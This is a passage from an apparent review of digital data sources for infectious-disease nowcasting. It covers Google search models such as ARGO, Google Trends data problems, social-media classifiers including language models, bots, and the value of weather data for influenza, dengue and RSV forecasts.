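In 2015, Yang, Santillana and Kou, in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, published a model designed to correct these failings. ARGO stands for "autoregression with Google search data". An autoregression predicts a series from its own past values, and ARGO adds current searches:

y(t) = μ + [α₁·y(t−1) + … + α₅₂·y(t−52)] + [β₁·X₁(t) + … + β₁₀₀·X₁₀₀(t)] + ε(t)

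In this formula, y(t) is the logit of the ILI rate in week t, and X₁(t) to X₁₀₀(t) are the logarithms of the search frequencies of 100 queries in the same week. The first bracket contains the official rates from the past year. The model refits the weights α and β and the constant μ every week on the latest 104 weeks of data, so a query's weight shrinks if its search frequency stops tracking influenza.

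That leaves 153 numbers to estimate from 104 data points, which ordinary regression cannot do. ARGO uses the lasso and minimises

sum of squared errors + λ × (sum of the absolute values of all α and β)

where a larger λ forces more weights to zero. On average it kept 14 of the 100 queries in any week. The early list included "basketball standings" and "march vacation", and the lasso often gave such terms no weight.

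Yang and colleagues ran the model retrospectively over March 2009 to July 2015, and for each week gave it official rates only up to the week before. They chose the queries using data up to March 2009 and again up to May 2010, so the selection did not draw on later seasons. The table shows the root mean squared error, which weights large misses heavily, divided by that of the persistence baseline. Values below 1 mean a smaller error than the baseline's. AR(3) is an autoregression on the three latest official rates.

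| Period | ARGO | AR(3) | Google Flu Trends | Google Flu Trends with AR(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 0.61 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 0.91 |
| 2009 pandemic | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 2010–11 season | 0.60 | 0.79 | 1.11 | 0.60 |
| 2011–12 season | 0.81 | 1.05 | 3.02 | 1.38 |
| 2012–13 season | 0.69 | 1.19 | 4.45 | 1.28 |
| 2013–14 season | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2014–15 season | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

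Over the whole period, the persistence baseline was typically off by 0.35 percentage points and ARGO by 0.21. ARGO beat the baseline in every season, including the one in which Google's own estimates were badly wrong. The results hardly changed when Yang and colleagues replaced the final ILI rates with the rates as first reported. Most of the difference between ARGO and the baseline is not visible in their correlations, which were 0.986 and 0.961. Woo and colleagues' correlation of 0.956 seems less impressive given the baseline's 0.961, although the countries and years differ.

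Much of ARGO's gain probably comes from the searches, since AR(3), which uses only official rates, barely improved on persistence. But ARGO also uses 52 weeks of past rates where AR(3) uses three, so part of its advantage could come from capturing seasonal patterns. A fair comparison uses a model with the same 52 weeks but no searches. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States* made that comparison for individual states from 2012 to 2017, and ARGO performed better. However, that version of ARGO also used electronic health records, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to the searches.

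ARGO estimates the week that has just ended. CDC publishes on Fridays, so search data give an agency a lead of somewhat less than a week. Search data don't always help. In *Influenza Epidemic Trend Surveillance and Prediction Based on Search Engine Data*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that data from the search engine Baidu could give earlier warning of influenza in China but could also make a deep learning model's predictions worse.

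### Noise, scaling and access in Google Trends

Most researchers outside Google rely on Google Trends, a public website that reports relative search interest. Its figures come from a random sample of searches, and the sample changes daily. If the sample for one week contains 2,000 searches for a term, that count will typically vary by about 45, or 2%, through chance alone. A count of 20 will typically vary by four or five, or more than 20%. Small regions and rare queries therefore produce very noisy series.

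The noise can be severe even for fairly popular terms. *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* (2021) compared repeated downloads of data for economic search terms and found correlations between downloads as low as 0.496. *Reliability of Google Trends* found that the correlation between searches and COVID-19 infections in Italian regions could change substantially with the day of the download. A correlation based on a single download may therefore be due to chance variation in that day's data.

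Averaging several downloads helps, but Google stores each result for 24 hours, so a team can get only one new sample a day. Collecting five samples for this week's nowcast would take most of the week.

Google Trends also sets the highest value in every request to 100 and scales the rest to match. If the true search shares for three weeks are 20, 40 and 50 per million, the website shows 40, 80 and 100. If the fourth week then reaches 100 per million, a new download shows 20, 40, 50 and 100, which halves the earlier figures. A model trained on the first download will give wrong estimates from the second. The scaling can also leak later information into a test on past data, because a low value in November may reveal that a much higher peak came in January.

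Google Trends also rounds values to whole numbers, so a rare query requested together with a popular one can come back as a row of zeros. *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series* (West, 2020) describes this problem and solves it by linking queries of different popularity through a chain of overlapping requests, which puts them all on one scale.

Google also reports zero whenever searches fall below an undisclosed privacy threshold. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, found that zeros in their US data rose by 40% at the start of 2024, and they suspect a change in Google's algorithm. To recover some of the lost signal, they grouped queries that rise and fall together and requested their combined volume, which is more likely to pass the threshold. In Tennessee, "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of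 pneumonia" had zeros in 96%, 63% and 86% of weeks, respectively. The combined request returned zeros in 40% of weeks, compared with 60% if the three separate series had been added together.

Djorno and colleagues then smoothed the noisiest series, using only past values, and removed long-term trends. Adding raw Google Trends data to a standard time-series model of US influenza admissions made it less accurate than using past admissions alone. Adding the cleaned data improved accuracy by 58% nationally and 24% for states. Djorno and colleagues call these retrospective estimates one-week-ahead forecasts, but they are nowcasts, because the model uses searches from the same week as the admissions.

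Choosing queries has also become harder. Yang and colleagues could use Google Correlate, which returned the queries whose search frequency best matched any series a user uploaded, but Google closed it in 2019. Djorno and colleagues started with 161 old terms and added those that Google Trends lists as related to "flu". They took that list for the whole period since 2004, whereas a stricter test would use only terms that were already prominent before the test began.

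Google Health Trends offers better data, but only to approved researchers. It gives search probabilities that users can compare across regions and periods. In July 2022 Google enlarged its sample and applied the change back to 1 January. Myburgh (2022), in *Infodemiologists Beware*, compared downloads of 421 terms in 30 countries from before and after the change. The typical correlation was about 0.96 for 2019, 2020 and 2021, but only 0.26 for the first months of 2022, when most of the new values were higher. If a model uses data from both before and after 1 January 2022, the effect of the larger sample could be misread as a rise in illness.

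Google (2025) announced an API for Trends data in July 2025. It returns values on a consistent scale, so adding a week no longer changes the earlier values. In August 2026 the API was still a trial version, and Google was admitting a limited number of applicants. It covers a moving window of 1,800 days, or about 257 weeks. A model that trains on 104 weeks has 153 left for testing, roughly three winters. Teams that want a longer record on this scale will have to save the data before it leaves the window.

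### News, COVID-19 and chatbots

Query counts do not show whether the people searching are ill. Suppose that 200 in every million searches are about flu when the ILI rate is 2%, and that alarming news adds 600 from healthy people. A model that assumes flu searches are proportional to the ILI rate will then estimate 8% instead of 2%.

Weekly refitting limits this damage but does not prevent it. During the 2012/13 season, an unprecedented surge in searches caused ARGO to miss the peak by one week, while Google Flu Trends missed it by about four. Past official rates also help, because they hold the estimate near recent levels when searches jump. *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance*, which extended ARGO to eight Latin American countries, gives this as one reason for including them. However, they also slow the model's response to unexpected changes in actual flu activity. At the start of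 the 2009 outbreak, ARGO's estimate was too low, and the model needed a week to shift weight from past rates to searches.

COVID-19 caused the same problem on a much larger scale. In early 2020 people looked up fever and cough because they were ill, because the news was frightening or because their government had just closed the schools. Infections and news coverage often rose together, so a high correlation between searches and cases in those months is not enough to tell whether people were responding to illness or to the news. In a model with a 104-week training window, searches from March 2020 affected the weights until March 2022. Developers can leave the most distorted weeks out of the training data but should keep them in the test data, because those are the weeks in which an agency would most want to know whether the model works. Cook and colleagues instead dropped two weeks of heavy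 media coverage from their evaluation.

Many people now put health questions to a chatbot instead of a search engine. If sick people make this switch more than others, flu searches will make up a smaller share of all searches at the same level of illness, and a fixed model will underestimate influenza. If all kinds of questions move to chatbots at the same rate, the share will stay about the same but become noisier. None of the influenza studies described here measures the effect. ARGO's original data end in 2015, and Djorno and colleagues did not test whether chatbots contributed to the extra zeros of 2024. Researchers have chosen queries by asking emergency-room patients what they searched for. Repeating such a survey every winter, with a question about chatbots, could show directly how fast patients' habits are changing.

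### Checks that reveal drift

Drift in a search signal can come from the search service or from the people using it. A developer can detect changes in the service by saving every download and regularly requesting the same past weeks again. Some differences are normal sampling noise, and *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies* recommends measuring it with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is close to 1 when repeated downloads agree. A sudden drop in the coefficient means that the data have changed. Myburgh could document the 2022 change only because of downloads made a month earlier for another project. Tracking a few queries unrelated to health also helps. If these jump in the same week as the flu queries, the cause is unlikely to be influenza.

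Changes in people's search behaviour show up when queries that used to rise and fall together diverge. In 2009, searches for "symptoms of flu" kept following the official rate, while searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" fell behind. A developer could have seen the problem by plotting the three queries separately, but not by looking at Google's single combined number.

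Once the official rate arrives, the developer should record both the size of the estimate's error and whether it was too high or too low. If errors were independent and equally likely to fall on either side, a set of eight would all fall on the same side about once in 128 times. Errors in neighbouring weeks tend to be similar, so an alarm for one-sided errors should require a run longer than eight. Google Flu Trends would still have triggered almost any such alarm. By the end of September 2012, before the season that made it notorious, at least 50 of its previous 58 estimates had been too high.

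Estimates can correlate closely with official data and still be far too high. During the 2012/13 season, Google Flu Trends explained 90% of the week-to-week variation in the national rate of influenza-like illness (R² = 0.90) but reported 2.7 times as much excess illness as the official data. A record of each estimate divided by the official rate would have revealed the overestimate.

The most useful check is to run a second copy of the model without search data, using the same official data and refitting it on the same weekly schedule. If the version with search data has been less accurate over the past couple of months, the agency can publish estimates from the version without it until the queries have been replaced or the data repaired.

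## Choosing and checking social media data

Unlike a search for "flu", a social media post often shows whether its author is ill, so developers can filter out posts that only discuss an illness. Twitter (now X) has been one of the most widely studied platforms for predicting influenza because its feed was public and fairly easy to collect, according to *Social Media as a Tool for Public Health*. Free access ended in 2023, so many published models rely on data that is now expensive or unavailable.

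### From posts to a weekly number

A developer collects posts that contain chosen keywords, keeps those that report a current illness, works out where their authors are, and divides by the total amount of posting:

weekly illness rate = posts reporting a current illness ÷ all posts from the same place that week

These invented posts show why counting the word "flu" is not enough.

| Post | Contains "flu" | Author is ill now |
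|---|---|---|
| "Day three of the flu and I still can't eat" | yes | yes |
| "Free flu jabs at the library until Friday" | yes | no |
| "Bird flu on a farm two villages away, worrying" | yes | no |
| "Had flu at Christmas, fine since New Year" | yes | no |
| "If my brother gives me flu before the exam I'm moving out" | yes | no |
| "39.4, shivering, every muscle hurts" | no | yes |

The keyword finds five posts, only one of them from a sick person, and misses the last post. A model could learn to allow for this if one in five matching posts always came from a sick person. But a television report about the farm could add thousands of posts like the third one without anyone falling ill.

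### Separating infection from awareness

In *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter*, Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze (2013) tested a system they had built before the 2012/13 season, when Google Flu Trends badly overestimated influenza. They downloaded tweets containing any of 269 health keywords, along with a 1% random sample of all tweets to measure total posting. They then used three classifiers in sequence to determine whether a tweet was about health, whether it was about influenza, and whether it reported an infection or only awareness of the disease.

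Human annotators had labelled 11,990 tweets from earlier seasons to train the two influenza classifiers. The infection classifier had a precision of 74%, meaning 74% of the tweets it accepted reported an infection. Its recall was 87%, meaning it found 87% of the tweets that reported an infection.

The researchers located tweets using GPS data and the places people gave in their profiles, which included real places such as "NYC" and made-up ones such as "Candy Land". They could locate only 22% of tweets. Over eight months they found 104,200 infection tweets from the United States and 4,800 from New York City. That is about 140 a week for the whole city, so a small town would have had too few for a useful count.

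The weekly share of infection tweets correlated at 0.93 with CDC's ILI data, compared with 0.75 for a simple keyword count. New York's health department ran a blind evaluation against its own emergency-department data and found correlations of 0.88 for the infection tweets and 0.72 for the keyword count. In the 13 weeks when the national rate changed most, the share of infection tweets moved in the same direction as that rate 11 times and the keyword count six times. The keyword count also jumped after a CDC press release in December and a press conference about bird flu in April, while the share of infection tweets hardly changed.

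A shared seasonal pattern can produce a high correlation, as with search queries, so Broniatowski and colleagues also removed the overall trend and compared the remaining weekly changes. The correlations were then 0.82 for infection tweets and 0.78 for keywords, a difference that could be due to chance. The tweets rose and fell at the same time as clinic visits, so, like the Korean prescription data, they were useful only because the data arrived sooner.

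### Sorting with language models

Language models, neural networks trained on large amounts of text, can use a word's context as well as the word itself. Running a large one on every post takes a lot of computing power. *Real-Time Influenza Surveillance Using DeepSeek-Augmented BERT Classification on Chinese Social Media* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the large model DeepSeek to label 2,500 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, then trained a much smaller network to reproduce the labels. The small network matched DeepSeek's labels on 85.1% of 375 later posts, compared with 64.5% for a keyword rule. DeepSeek agreed with human experts on 91.5% of 200 posts, but the researchers had adjusted its instructions using those same posts.

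Better sorting barely improved influenza tracking. Weekly changes in the resulting index had a correlation of 0.523 with changes in the official rate of influenza-like illness in Guangdong province, compared with 0.481 for the keyword-based index. That difference is negligible with only 44 weeks of data.

The denominator may be part of the problem. Chen and colleagues divided by the posts they had collected using influenza keywords, not by all Weibo posts. If 300 of 1,000 collected posts report illness, the index is 300 per 1,000. Even with a perfect classifier, a news story that adds 1,000 comments to the collection would halve the index to 150 per 1,000, and an epidemic that doubles both the illness reports and the other collected posts would leave it unchanged.

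The index peaked a week before the official rate, but this was a single epidemic wave. The smoothing method, in its usual form, also uses data from three later weeks, so an analyst working at the time could not have identified the peak that way.

A classifier can also score well on a standard test and still make serious mistakes. In *Concept-Aware Learning Framework for Detecting Common Symptoms in Social Media Text*, Van Supranes, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a network that reached an F1 score of 0.871 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). They then tested it on pairs of posts that differed in one detail, such as whether a fever was recent or long past, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. The network got 34% of all pairs right, but only 6% of those that differed in timing. A classifier that counts recovered people as sick will keep the estimate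 high after an epidemic has peaked.

Adding edited posts to the training data and teaching the network to recognise details such as timing and recovery raised the overall figure to 83%. GPT-4.1 reached 92% with only written instructions but had a lower F1 score on the standard test (0.776), so developers need both kinds of test.

Performance also varies by language. Jannah, Nishiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Disparities in Large Language Model–Based Symptom Detection for Global Disease Surveillance*, tested GPT-5 on the same 640 invented posts in 12 languages. Its F1 score ranged from 0.812 in Japanese, the original language, to 0.716 in Lao. Its precision for influenza averaged 0.613, so nearly four in ten of the posts it labelled as influenza were labelled wrongly. Differences between countries in the number of labelled posts may therefore reflect the classifier's accuracy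 in each language as much as the level of disease.

### Who posts, and when

News coverage can inflate a count of illness reports even after a classifier has filtered the posts. Suppose a classifier accepts 85% of illness reports and wrongly accepts 10% of other flu posts. In a week with 1,000 of each, it counts 850 + 100 = 950. If news coverage raises the number of other posts to 10,000, it counts 850 + 1,000 = 1,850, almost twice as many, although no more people are ill. A keyword count would have risen from 2,000 to 11,000, so the classifier removes most of the false rise, but what remains could still be mistaken for an epidemic.

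The news can also prompt sick people to post. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Infectious Disease Surveillance*, used a classifier with 94.8% accuracy to find people who reported their own COVID-19 infections on Twitter. These posts peaked on 2 October 2020, when President Trump announced a positive test, and again on 21 November, when many of them also discussed the US election. Xie and colleagues attribute both peaks to these events, not to a rise in infections. Many of the posts may still have been accurate, but some may have been untrue, since a classifier can detect that a post reports an infection but can't verify it. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) makes the same point about posts on drug use.

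Sorting posts does not change who uses the platform either. Broniatowski and colleagues acknowledge that Twitter under-represents older people and young children, but argue that this may matter little for national trends. That is reasonable as long as each epidemic affects age groups in similar proportions, because a model can learn how many clinic visits usually accompany a given number of posts. But if one winter's virus mainly affects people over 70, clinic visits will rise much more than posts, and the model will underestimate the epidemic.

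### Twitter in a neural network for Greece

In *Long Short-term Memory–Based Prediction of the Spread of Influenza-Like Illness*, Athanasiou, Fragkozidis and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter and weather data improve predictions based on official surveillance. They used weekly Greek data from 2010 to 2019 and trained a separate LSTM on each source. The surveillance model received two numbers a week, the count of influenza-like illness cases and the count of related hospital visits. The weather model received eight measurements a week for each of 13 regions, or 104 in total.

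The Twitter model received 224 numbers a week, derived from 337,923 Greek tweets. The researchers grouped words with similar meanings into 30 clusters, then counted how often the clusters of illness-related words, and pairs of clusters, appeared each week. They also counted the tweets and users in each region. They split every series except the cluster-pair counts into trend, seasonal pattern and remainder. They did not separate tweets reporting illness from other tweets, and their keywords included "migraine", "asthma" and "vaccine".

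Each model used data from the previous four weeks to predict ILI cases for the current week and for one and two weeks ahead. To combine sources, the researchers joined the trained LSTM layers to a shared output layer and retrained the combined model. They tested the models on each year in turn after training on the other nine. The mean absolute errors in the table appear to be based on rescaled case counts, so they are useful only for comparing the models.

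| Data used | Current week | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 0.090 | 0.115 | 0.121 |
| Weather | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.122 |
| Twitter | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.286 |
| Surveillance and weather | 0.073 | 0.093 | 0.121 |
| All three | 0.069 | 0.083 | 0.104 |

In the study by Athanasiou and colleagues, Twitter alone was clearly the worst source. They attribute this mainly to the limited, uneven and declining use of Twitter in Greece, though the unsorted tweets may also have contributed. In a Korean study, tweet counts were not statistically significant.

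Adding Twitter data to surveillance and weather data reduced the error by about 5% for the current week, 10% one week ahead and 14% two weeks ahead. None of these improvements was statistically significant. The researchers also trained the two models differently. They kept the weather layer fixed in the two-source model but let all the layers adjust in the three-source model, so some of the gain could come from the extra training rather than the Twitter data.

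The study cannot show how much Twitter data adds to surveillance data, because none of its models combines only those two sources. It also has no persistence baseline. The study kept each test year out of training, but it trained the model for 2012 on data from 2013 to 2019, which a forecaster in 2012 would not have had.

The errors in the study's abstract are root mean squared errors for predictions two weeks ahead, and at least some of the published two-week figures must be wrong. The Twitter model's root mean squared error is given as 0.264 and its mean absolute error as 0.286, but a root mean squared error cannot be smaller than the mean absolute error. The two-week figures are also almost identical to the one-week figures, which suggests a copying mistake. The conclusion that Twitter and weather data can "significantly" supplement surveillance is therefore too strong for Twitter data.

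### The end of free Twitter data

In February 2023, Twitter announced the end of free access to its API, the interface through which programs download posts. According to *X is testing a pay-per-use pricing model for its API*, a $100-a-month plan followed in March and later rose to $200. Developers who needed more data had to pay $5,000 a month, Heise's *Usage-based instead of flat rate* reported. Twitter also closed its programme for academics, which had let them retrieve every post on a topic.

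X began charging for each request in February 2026. It kept free access only for "for-good public utility apps", according to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026). A health agency's system might qualify. Otherwise, reading a post costs $0.005, according to Xpoz's *Understanding Twitter API Pricing Tiers and Alternatives* (2026), a guide from a company that sells an alternative. At that price, the 7.3 million tweets in Xie and colleagues' study would cost $36,500, and the 1.3 billion that Broniatowski and colleagues downloaded for free would cost $6.5 million.

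European researchers may get better access. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to share data with researchers, and in July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply. X has six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). The law is mainly concerned with systemic risks such as illegal content and election interference, as Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, so it is unclear whether routine influenza surveillance would qualify.

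A model trained on tweets cannot run properly without them, and a partial loss can be harder to notice than a complete one. In October 2012, Broniatowski and colleagues' download of health tweets failed for a week while the random sample kept arriving. They excluded those days because dividing the incomplete count by the full total would have produced a false drop in influenza. A program should record missing posts as missing rather than as zero, and switch to a version of the model trained without them.

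### Other platforms and moving users

Some researchers now work with samples of X posts. *Vaccination Conversations on X in Spanish and Catalan* used a commercial tool that returns a random sample covering an undisclosed share of the conversation. Such a sample is adequate for studying opinions, but in surveillance a change in the sampled share would look like a change in illness.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, closed its research tool CrowdTangle in August 2024 and replaced it with a library with more limited access, according to *Mpox on Instagram*. Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, has a public API. Researchers have also used Reddit, although *Monitoring the opioid epidemic via social media discussions* notes that Twitter's data could locate users by county. For stomach infections, *Review GIDE* (2025) applied language models to restaurant reviews, which can come from people who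 never see a doctor. In *Effective Training Data Extraction Method to Improve Influenza Outbreak Prediction*, Jang, Kim and Kim trained an LSTM on news articles, which are easier to obtain than posts but measure press coverage more directly than illness.

None of these sources can simply replace Twitter in a trained model. A network that has learned how many tweets accompany an ILI rate of 3% can't apply that relationship to Bluesky posts. It needs new training data, preferably from several winters, and the new platform may change during that time too. In *A decade of discourse*, a search for English-language Bluesky posts about immigration found 120,504 from 2023 and 938,183 from 2024, nearly eight times as many. Dividing by the total number of posts corrects for growth, but not for a change in the kind of people who join.

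The same problem affects the platform that users leave. If young adults move elsewhere and older users stay, the number of illness posts per million can change while the ILI rate does not. Developers can check for this by following a fixed group of active accounts alongside the total and, as with searches, plotting the ratio of the platform's illness rate to the official rate.

### Automated and coordinated posting

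Automated accounts, or bots, can raise or lower an estimate of illness. Suppose 200 of every million posts report illness. If bots add 250,000 advertisements, the rate falls to 160 per million. If they instead add 200 copies of a post about having a fever, the rate doubles. A network trained on data from a period with many bots will also make errors when the platform removes them, because the rate will change without any change in illness.

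Chen and colleagues removed 67,234 duplicates and 52,339 posts by bots or institutions, together almost a third of the 389,959 posts they had collected. Athanasiou and colleagues used Botometer, a program that estimates whether an account is automated. *Food Access in New York City During the COVID-19 Pandemic* acknowledges that such filters can remove real people and leave bots in. If the filter changes between training and use, its mistakes change as well, so developers should apply the same version to the whole series.

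Coordinated posting is harder to filter because the accounts may belong to real people. A campaign against a vaccine could ask supporters to post that it gave them a fever. Removing exact copies doesn't catch these posts if each person changes the wording, and it can delete genuine reports, since two sick people may both write "fever again". Counting each person once, as Xie and colleagues did, limits the effect of a few very active accounts but not of a large campaign. The agency should inspect the posts before it publishes an estimate if a sudden rise comes mostly from new accounts or from accounts that share the same links.

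## Choosing and checking weather data

News coverage, bots and platform closures distort search and social media data but not weather data. However, the weather follows the same yearly cycle as many diseases, so a developer has to check that adding weather data improves a forecast that already accounts for the time of year.

### How weather affects infections

In laboratory experiments, influenza viruses survived longer in dry air and spread more easily between guinea pigs. People in developed countries spend about 90% of their time indoors, but outdoor humidity still matters, as Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2017), in *The use of ambient humidity conditions to improve influenza forecast*, explain. Heating warms winter air without adding moisture, so the absolute humidity (the amount of water vapour in the air) is about as low inside as outside. They describe the effect with the formula

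R₀(t) = R₀min + (R₀max − R₀min) × e^(−180·q(t))

Here R₀ is the number of people one infectious person would infect if nobody were immune, R₀min and R₀max are its minimum and maximum, and q is the kilograms of water vapour in each kilogram of air. If the minimum is 1 and the maximum is 2, R₀ is 1.58 on a dry winter day with q = 0.003 and 1.07 on a humid summer day with q = 0.015.

Low temperatures also favour influenza, and very humid air may too, according to *Characterizing the interactions between influenza and respiratory syncytial viruses*. Weather also changes how much time people spend together indoors, where respiratory viruses spread most easily.

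Weather affects dengue through the *Aedes* mosquitoes that carry it. Warmth speeds up the mosquitoes' development, makes them bite more often and shortens the time the virus needs inside them before they can pass it on. Rain leaves standing water where they breed, although a violent storm can wash them away.

These steps take time, so dengue responds to weather slowly. In Mexico, cases correlated most strongly with humidity one month earlier, rainfall three months earlier and temperature four months earlier. *Prediction of Dengue Outbreaks Based on Disease Surveillance and Meteorological Data* used similar lags of three months for temperature and two to three months for rain. Influenza spreads without mosquitoes, and symptoms appear one to four days after infection. *Integrating distributed lag non-linear models and deep learning reveals meteorological drivers*, a study of Putian, China,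 therefore looked for weather effects within 15 days.

The lag between weather and disease determines which weather data a forecast needs. If dengue follows temperature by four months, a forecast three months ahead can use temperatures that stations have already recorded. But a forecast of influenza four weeks ahead depends on future weather if influenza follows humidity by two weeks or less.

### Separating weather from the calendar

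Temperature follows influenza's season, as searches about basketball do, so a network trained on it alone can score well even if temperature has no effect on the virus. The weather LSTM that beat official counts in the Greek study by Athanasiou and colleagues may have gained some of its accuracy this way. *Long short-term memory-based forecasting of influenza epidemics using surveillance and meteorological data* found that temperature was the most influential of three added inputs for Tokyo. The other two were humidity and public holidays, so temperature may also have substituted for the date in that study.

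A developer can measure what weather adds by training the same model twice on past counts and the time of year, once with weather data and once without. A third version that uses the long-term average for each date instead of the measured weather is also useful. That average is the same every year, so it can describe the usual season but not an unusually cold or dry week.

Shaman and colleagues ran a test of this kind on ten influenza seasons in 95 US cities, using models that simulate how an epidemic spreads. When they added humidity, 3.8% more forecasts of the peak week and 4.4% more forecasts of the peak's size were accurate, one to four weeks ahead. But the average humidity for the date generally gave better forecasts than the humidity measured at stations. The version without humidity had no seasonal element, so much of the gain probably came from telling winter from summer. Some of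 the influenza data also came from Google Flu Trends estimates, which had large errors.

*Forecasting of influenza activity and associated hospital admission burden*, a Hong Kong study, included a monthly term in its models from the start. The model with the best weighted interval score, which rates a forecast's whole range rather than just its central value, used past influenza activity, the month, ozone levels and school holidays. Models that also included temperature had the smallest errors in their central estimates. Once a model includes the month, whether temperature appears to improve forecasts can depend on the score used.

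### Dengue in Mexico

The most thorough comparison is *Evaluating the performance of infectious disease forecasts* (Johansson, Reich and colleagues, 2016). They used monthly dengue reports from 1985 to 2012 for Mexico and 17 of its states, and forecast one to six months ahead with 39 statistical models. They trained the models on the first five years and compared them on the next 18, refitting every month on the data up to that point. They kept the last five years for a final test.

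A model that used only the month of the year explained about 24% of the variation in national dengue cases. None of the twelve models that used only weather did better. Past case counts helped far more, especially when a model combined last month's count with counts from the same season in earlier years. The earlier years matter partly because a large epidemic leaves many people temporarily immune, so the next seasons tend to be smaller. Adding weather to these seasonal models barely changed their accuracy in forecasting one to four months ahead.

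In nine of the 17 states, the model that made the best short-range forecasts in 1990–2007 included weather. Jalisco was the only state where weather clearly helped both in that period and in the final test on 2008–2012. In Michoacán, the chosen temperature model performed poorly in the final test. With 39 models to choose from in each state, some will do well by chance, and a weather variable that happened to fit past data can make later forecasts worse.

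Even the best models were of little use to a health agency for forecasts more than a month ahead. At three months or more, their 95% intervals for the peak season generally ranged from almost no cases to more than Mexico had ever reported.

Johansson and colleagues tested only models in which weather has a linear effect on the logarithm of cases. Real effects can be nonlinear. For example, moderate rain can create breeding sites, while extreme rain can destroy them. A neural network could learn such a relationship, so the Mexican result doesn't rule out a benefit from weather data in deep learning. Given that result, though, a network with weather data should have to beat a seasonal model built on dengue counts alone.

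### Newer evidence on dengue

*Prediction of Dengue Outbreaks* reached a more favourable conclusion about weather. Of its five models, the one using only the month did worst and the one combining weather with past counts did best. The weather-only model did about as well as one based on past counts. However, no model combined past counts with the month, so some of the gain from weather could still be seasonal.

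Beal, Osorio and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Dengue*, largely avoided this problem in four Colombian cities by building separate models for each calendar month. Every model for January in Cali learned only from other Januaries in Cali, so it could not improve its forecasts by identifying the season. They compared models that could use local weather, ocean temperatures and past cases with models that used past cases alone. The table shows how many of the 48 combinations of city and month had better forecasts from the models that could use climate data.

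| Forecast made | Climate model better, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| 1 month ahead | 6 |
| 3 months ahead | 25 |
| 6 months ahead | 33 |

The six-month result is encouraging but not decisive. Past cases are a weak baseline that far ahead, and at three and six months just over half of the case-only models did no better than the long-term average. The climate models also used decision trees, while the case-only models used linear regression. Each model had at most 16 years of data. Beal and colleagues tested it by leaving out one year at a time, so, as in the Greek study, it was trained partly on years after the one it was forecasting.

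*Dengue hospitalizations in Brazil* (Palmer, Motta and colleagues, 2026) describes LSTMs trained to forecast hospital admissions up to eight weeks ahead in 27 regions. When admissions data arrived without delay, the most accurate networks usually used admissions alone or admissions plus weather data. When the admissions data arrived eight weeks late, which is closer to reality, the best networks more often included doctors' searches for dengue on a medical app. The weather data also included a marker for the season, so any gain over admissions alone could come from that marker rather than from the weather. Palmer and colleagues also tuned the networks on the test data, which probably makes all the results look better than they would be in use.

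Brazil has also held forecasting challenges for whole dengue seasons. In 2024, the organisers supplied six teams with dengue and climate data for five states. *Leveraging probabilistic forecasts for dengue preparedness and control* reports that no model was consistently the best, especially in that year's unusual conditions. The developer of one climate-based model said it was among the best during the record 2024 epidemic, in the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *New models improve dengue forecasting in Brazil amid unprecedented outbreaks*. The same piece announced a 2026 round.

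The 2025 challenge compared 15 models, five of them neural networks or other machine-learning models. *Infodengue-Mosqlimate Challenge 2025 Ensemble models results* (Coelho, 2025) reports that a combination of the top five models was on average 12% more accurate than the best single model in tests on past seasons. The published rankings don't compare any model with a version of itself that leaves out weather data, so they can't show how much the weather data contributed.

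### A climate-aware deep learning framework

Hong and Baker (2025), in *A Climate-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Generalizable Epidemic Forecasting*, built a system to forecast hospital admissions for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) in places where current case reports are missing. They used weekly admissions from 34 US states, each with at least six years of data, along with temperature, rain, snow and wind.

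The framework, ForecastNet-XCL, first uses a set of decision trees to estimate the RSV level from recent weather and the calendar. These estimates replace recent case counts. A neural network then processes 16 weeks of the estimates, the weather and the calendar data. It combines an LSTM with a convolutional network, which detects short patterns in a series. The calendar data include holidays and the week number w, coded as sin(2πw/52) and cos(2πw/52) so that the last week of December and the first week of January have similar values.

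Hong and Baker first compared six simpler models on forecasts one week ahead, giving all of them actual recent RSV counts. Decision trees were more accurate than the deep networks. Their total error equaled 26% of all admissions, compared with 31% for a combined convolutional network and LSTM, 33% for an LSTM alone and 46% for a linear model. The comparison did not include a persistence baseline.

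The full framework is meant for forecasts of a year or more. Hong and Baker report that it beat the other networks, the decision trees and a seasonal ARIMA model, but they give the scores only in graphs. Its clearest gain came from sharing data between states. A version trained on seven varied states and then adjusted with one year of local data beat versions trained on three years of local data alone. This could be useful where surveillance has recently begun.

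In the long-range test, the framework forecast RSV for weeks many months ahead using the weather that stations later recorded for those weeks, which no forecaster would have had. Hong and Baker acknowledge this and propose using weather forecasts in practice, but they did not measure how much less accurate the framework would be with them. Forecasts of day-to-day weather are of little use beyond about two weeks, and seasonal outlooks only indicate whether a period is likely to be warmer or wetter than usual.

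The researchers also did not test the framework without weather data. RSV returns every winter in most states, so a network could learn its usual course from the week number alone. The study therefore shows that the framework can reproduce RSV seasons, but not whether the weather data helped.

### Three practical errors

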